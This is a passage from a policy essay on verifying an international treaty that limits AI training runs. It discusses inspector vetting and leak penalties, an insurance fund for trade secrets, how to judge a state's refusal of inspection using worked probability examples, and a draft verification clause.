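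The obvious first step is to drop the limit and pay inspectors much more. The next is a cooling-off period, during which former inspectors may not work for any developer. Two years would be reasonable, since by then a $60 million model should cost less than $7 million to match, although a method that no rival had found could still be worth a great deal. Few engineers would accept the ban without pay. If 14 of 100 inspectors left each year, and each received an industry salary for two years, the scheme would cost between $14 million and $84 million a year, which is how much value D's chips lose in one to six weeks.

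California, where several leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The treaty, or an act of Congress carrying it out, would have to override that rule. The EU's rules for outside experts mainly cover their earlier ties rather than their later jobs.

### Rivals on the same team

The people best able to spot a disguised training run probably work for D's competitors or for governments that compete with State A. Excluding them all could leave a team that D's engineers can easily fool.

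Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that thirty American inspectors lived beside a rival's missile factory, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both hosts knew whom the inspectors worked for and could guard against them. In the treaties the researchers studied, two-country agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while agreements among many countries used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. The researchers recommend a new institution for AI, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

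Inspectors employed by an international body may not be neutral, because their home governments can put pressure on them through their citizenship, their families and often the careers they will return to. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to gather intelligence for itself.

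A drafter could have experts from rival states write the program that checks D's records without giving them access to the records. State A's own experts would read the program before anyone ran it. Permanent staff would then run it at D's site in pairs from different countries, with an escort from State A. The rival experts would see only the result and could propose another test if it looked wrong. MIRI's draft instead puts American and Chinese inspectors on site together, which gives both governments direct assurance but exposes more to each.

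Having inspectors work in pairs makes secret recording harder, because each can report the other. It does little to stop them from remembering what they see, so the agreement should limit how many inspectors see any item in the top secrecy grade and require a list of their names.

### Making a leak expensive

The OPCW can punish a former employee with a written censure, a ban on working there again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as savings in its staff fund. These penalties would not deter an AI inspector with an offer from industry. An engineer paid $3 million a year earns more in four months than someone paid $130,000 a year earns in seven years.

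The party that gains from a leak has much more to lose. An agreement could require a developer that knowingly uses a leaked secret to repay what it saved. For an architecture as good as the transformer, that would be about $370 million on a single run of D's size. A government whose intelligence service planted an inspector could lose the right to nominate any for ten years. Each party would also have to make leaking by inspectors a crime and agree in advance when inspectors lose their immunity. The OPCW's condition that damage has already occurred is too strict for AI, because the damage may stay hidden for years.

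D would still need compensation when nobody could identify the culprit. If 50 sites of D's size each paid 0.1% of their chips' value into an insurance fund every year, the fund would collect $150 million annually and could cover a $370 million loss after two and a half years. D would declare each secret's value in advance, and its payments would rise with the total, so exaggerating would cost it money.

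A panel could then pay part of the declared value if D showed that an inspector had seen the secret and that a rival had started using it soon afterwards. Some payments would go to developers whose rivals had found the idea independently. That error is tolerable because the fund is meant to make inspection acceptable, and D would otherwise have to prove a theft that may have left no trace.

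## Deciding whether a refusal is justified

Vetting, cooling-off periods and an insurance fund would calm many of D's fears, but some governments will still turn inspectors away, and somebody has to judge whether they are justified. State A has said only that it is protecting D's trade secrets. If the inspectorate accepted this claim at face value, any state could use it to block inspection of a developer, but treating it as proof of a violation would mean accusing honest states. The judgement is easier if both sides have to make specific statements that a third party can test.

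### From a claim to a decision

The best model for judging a refusal is the challenge inspection procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, set out in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches. It may cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a room, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

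In an AI agreement, inspectors should have to give written reasons for access before the developer has to justify a refusal. The model Additional Protocol, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), requires this of the IAEA. It also bars the agency from drawing conclusions about an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to explain it. Inspectors should give their reasons first because they are asking to enter a private site, and having to give a reason discourages searches without a specific concern.

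But the inspectors should not have to reveal their sources. The now-collapsed 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required the IAEA to give Iran the basis for its concerns about a suspicious site. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* warned that intelligence services might stop sharing tips as a result. At D's gate, the inspectors could say that the site's power use suggests a long training run, without saying who measured it.

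State A then has to identify the secret, because only State A and D know what it is. A description such as "the settings column in the job logs" is enough and doesn't reveal the secret itself. State A must also explain how the requested access would expose that item, including who would see what and how a rival could use it. If the inspectors have asked only for chip counts and job times, State A will struggle to explain how they could learn D's architecture from that data.

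State A should also be the first to propose another way to answer the question, since it knows what records D's systems can produce. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the IAEA can, at a state's request, draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a plant and measure what crosses it. If State A's proposal leaves the question open, the inspectors must say what is missing and offer the least intrusive access that would supply it. If they don't offer such access, State A cannot be faulted for failing to accept it.

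If the two sides still disagree, neutral experts should examine the disputed item on site. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps nationals of both the accusing and the accused state off challenge inspection teams, and the same rule would suit these experts. If they cannot tell whether a column is secret, they should let State A cover it, because an unnecessary cover does little harm. If they cannot tell whether a cover hides the answer, State A should have to remove it or find another way to answer, because otherwise it would benefit from the confusion.

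This process needs a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival, or at least five days including the 12 hours' notice. The Iran deal allowed 24 days, and a further 30 if Iran disputed the outcome. D's site could complete 83% of a training run at the limit in 24 days, and nearly two full runs in 54.

The Iran deal also left doubt about who made the final decision. According to Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, five of the eight members of a joint commission could settle a dispute, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision without one Western vote. But a critic at the Hudson Institute pointed out that the text only let the commission "advise" on what was necessary, which Iran could read as not binding. An AI agreement should state that the experts decide, and leave the penalties to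 governments.

### The argument that no innocent reason remains

Suppose State A goes through this procedure and still refuses. An innocent reason is one that a state keeping its obligations could have, and the case against State A is that it has none left:

1. Some form of access answers the inspectors' question.
2. That access does not expose the secret.
3. The inspectors offered it on fair terms.
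4. A state with nothing to hide would accept.
5. So State A has no innocent reason to refuse.

Suitable access may not exist. David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Harack and colleagues also describe a logical difficulty, which is that a state can easily show that something exists but struggles to show that something does not.

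Their partial answer is that computing power is finite, so each job D accounts for leaves less room for a hidden one. Even at top speed, a run at the limit would take 40% of D's chip time over 29 days. If D can account for a little over 60% of its chip time, and its records survive spot checks, the remaining chip time was too little for a run at the limit that month. For a run spread over two months, D would have to account for a little over 80%. This method can answer the question about D's own site, but not about secret sites elsewhere. If D kept no records that anyone could check, the premise fails and we can infer little about D from its refusal.

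Leaks are a harder problem because an inspector may learn something that neither side foresaw. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this problem will grow as AI improves. Software that can detect a forbidden run in a set of records can also be used to infer other things from them. Even a series of totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts can combine this information with satellite images, hiring data and publications. They can also store the records and study them again with better systems, so State A has to consider what a rival might extract in five years.

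Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears such inferences hands over less data. This leaves more doubt about whether it complies, so its rivals ask for more access and its fear grows. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's objection is strong against any offer that lets inspectors take D's logs home. It is much weaker if the logs stay at D's site and only a yes or no leaves, because no future analyst can extract more from that than the answer. The inspectors would still remember what they saw, and Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole agreement against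 a hostile state.

The premise should therefore be weakened to say that the access exposes a small amount of information, which D can measure beforehand and insure against. State A could fairly ask to see the results of a leakage test before agreeing, and the inspectors should have them ready.

Fair terms are hard to set when one state is ahead. If State A's developers lead State B's by a year and both open their records, State B learns when a better model is coming while State A learns little. Daley thinks a leader who expects its advantage to last has little incentive to accept monitoring, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own draft. These are reasons to stay out of an agreement or to bargain before signing, but State A has signed and has since benefited from other states' restraint. If it has pulled ahead since then and regrets the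 deal, it can withdraw openly, which at least warns the other states. An inspection that reports only whether developers kept to the limit would also reveal far less about the leader's work than an exchange of logs.

### Why an honest state might still refuse

The weakest premise is that a state with nothing to hide would accept inspection, and Saddam Hussein's Iraq is a counterexample. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Iraq kept obstructing UN inspectors because it feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected the regime. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had broken its duty to cooperate, but people who inferred from the obstruction that it had these weapons were wrong.

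A state may also fear that allowing one inspection will set a precedent, as Iran did during the Kalaye dispute. The agreement can require a reason for every request and state that a concession at one site creates no duty at another. A state that still cites precedent has a much weaker case for refusing.

The sovereignty objection is harder to answer, because a government can sincerely object to foreign officials on its soil regardless of what they would see. China resisted American audit inspections for two decades before the 2022 protocol, and the audit papers turned out to be ordinary. The objection fails in law, because State A exercised its sovereignty when it signed the agreement, but sovereignty is still a plausible motive for the refusal.

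D might also do secret work for the army at the same site. North Korea gave military use as its reason for closing two sites to the IAEA, according to the United Nations-hosted account of the dispute. State A should then cite security instead of trade secrets, though security would rarely justify closing the whole site. If the dispute concerns a single month, D could leave up to 39% of its chip time unexplained and still show that no run reached the limit. An army that needs more than that share should have its own declared chips.

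Domestic politics can stop a government from agreeing to inspections it would like to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Moscow's refusal of four more inspections did not show that it planned to cheat. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) also holds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. A government blocked by its own parliament or security service can still preserve the records, say who is blocking it and let a neutral expert in. If it does none of these, its excuse becomes less credible.

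Some apparent refusals are due to incompetence. An official may misread the agreement, or D may have lost its logs in a software upgrade. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has handled many failures to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention with informal clarification and technical help. An AI inspectorate should offer to send technicians before it accuses anyone. A state that is only disorganized will usually accept the help, and a state that opens its site but cannot find its records has not refused.

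None of these replies rules out every innocent reason for refusing, so the argument supports only a narrower conclusion. If State A refuses an offer that protects D's trade secrets, then protecting those secrets is not why it refused. It may be hiding a training run, but it may also be refusing because of pride, a secret army contract or pressure from a coalition partner.

### How far a refusal should raise suspicion

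The inspectors can put rough numbers on this. Suppose 10% of suspected sites hide a violation, and 90% of violators would refuse the offer. The missing figure is the share of innocent states that would refuse it too. The chance of a violation, given a refusal, is:

chance = (violators who refuse) ÷ (violators who refuse + innocent states that refuse)

In an example with 1,000 suspected sites, 100 hide a violation, and states refuse inspection at 90 of those. If states also refuse at half of the 900 innocent sites, there are 540 refusals, and 90 of them, or 17%, involve a violation. If states refuse at 5% of the innocent sites, the share is 90 of 135, or 67%. If they refuse at 1%, it is 90 of 99, or 91%.

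State A behaves the same way in all three cases, and only the offer changes. Half of innocent states might well refuse a demand to hand over D's code and logs. Few would refuse to let inspectors read job times at D's own site with the settings covered. Brazil similarly settled at Resende once it could cover its bearings. The inspection offered must also be able to reveal a violation, or violators will accept it. A violator would readily give a tour of the chip hall, for example, so inspectors would learn nothing from its consent.

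These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows how likely it is that a developer that refuses inspection is in violation, under different starting assumptions, with violators still refusing 90% of the time.

| Innocent states that refuse | 1% of suspected sites hide a violation | 10% do | 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 17% | 44% |
| 5% | 15% | 67% | 89% |
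| 1% | 48% | 91% | 97% |

Refusing even an excellent offer is weak evidence of a violation if there was little suspicion to begin with. If only half of violators refuse, because the rest hope to fool the inspectors, the middle figure falls from 67% to 53%.

The inspectors will also be unsure how good their offer looks to State A. If they think it equally likely that 1% or 50% of innocent states would refuse, the chance that a refusing state is guilty is 28%. Averaging the chances for the two cases, 91% and 17%, would give 54%, which is too high because most of the innocent refusals come from the case where the offer was bad. And if one innocent state in ten would refuse any offer, out of pride or politics, the chance of guilt can never exceed 50%, however well the inspectors design the access.

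### Breach, doubt and proof

After a refusal, the inspectorate could find that State A broke its duty to give access, report that it cannot confirm whether State A is complying, or find that State A carried out a forbidden run. Panda notes that nuclear inspection uses "noncompliance" both for failing to submit to safeguards and for violating them, which can cause confusion. An AI agreement should use a different word for each.

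North Korea's case shows how to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, analysis of samples suggested that the country had plutonium it had not declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. American satellite images showed the structures, which the North Koreans had planted trees to disguise. North Korea refused a visit, then a formal special inspection in February 1993.

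On 1 April the IAEA board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. Separately, it found that the agency was "not able to verify" that nobody had diverted nuclear material, but it did not find that North Korea had diverted any. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the suspicion of diversion looks sound, but the board had claimed only what it could support.

Under the standard nuclear agreement, when the board makes a finding of doubt, it must consider how much assurance it already has and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state can take most disputes about the agreement to arbitration, but not a dispute over this finding, so it cannot delay the finding that way.

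A finding that a violation occurred needs evidence of the violation itself. In 2020, after investigating several chemical attacks from March 2017, an OPCW team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried them out. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) describes this as the first time the organisation's staff had formally charged a member state.

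Refusing a good offer is enough to support the findings of breach and doubt against State A. It is not enough to find that D carried out a forbidden run, because even at 67% one accusation in three would be false. Other evidence could justify that finding. If D had also deleted logs off schedule, which is 25 times as common among cheats in the earlier invented figures, the chance would rise from 67% to 98%. That assumes the deletion and the refusal are independent, and they may not be, since a panicky but honest official could be responsible for both.

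Whether a refusal is a breach is also a separate question from whether it leaves compliance in doubt. If the experts agree that no safe form of access exists, State A may refuse without breaking its duty, but the inspectors still cannot confirm that it kept to the limit. If State A keeps the inspectors out and the electricity company's records prove that the site was switched off all month, State A is in breach even though nobody doubts that it kept to the limit.

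### A model clause

Penalties for State A should follow from the breach, and restrictions on D's chips from the doubt. A clause on those lines could read:

1. The inspectorate may request access to any site where it has reason to suspect an undeclared run above the limit. It shall give the reason in writing but need not identify its sources.
2. On receiving the request, the host state shall make the operator preserve all records of chip use, and shall let inspectors monitor equipment leaving the site.
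3. The host state may limit access to protect a trade secret. Within 24 hours it shall identify the item, explain how the requested access would expose it, and propose another way to answer the inspectorate's question.
4. If the proposal leaves the question open, the inspectorate shall say why within 24 hours and offer the least intrusive access that would answer it. It shall state what information that access would reveal.
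5. If the two sides still disagree, three experts from a list approved in advance by all parties shall decide within 48 hours. No expert may be a national of the host state or of a state that asked for the inspection. The experts shall protect an item if they cannot tell whether it is secret, and reject a limit if they cannot tell whether it hides the answer.
6. The host state shall carry out the decision within 24 hours. Its own law does not excuse delay. Access at one site creates no duty at another.
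7. A host state that does not carry out the decision is in breach of its duty to give access.
8. Whenever the inspectorate cannot confirm compliance, for whatever reason, it shall say so. Until it can, the operator shall switch off as many chips as correspond to the chip time it has not explained.
9. The inspectorate shall not find that a forbidden run took place on the strength of a refusal alone. It may weigh a refusal together with other evidence.
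10. A host state that pleads national security shall follow the same steps.

The four deadlines add up to five days, the same as the chemical convention's minimum. Paragraph 2 stops D from secretly erasing the evidence in that time.

Paragraph 8 gives State A a reason to settle that a fine would not provide. D would lose all of its $4.8 million a day in rental income if it explained none of its chip time, and about $1.9 million a day if it explained 60%. The rule is hard on a developer whose secrecy claim the experts upheld, so the insurance fund should pay its losses.
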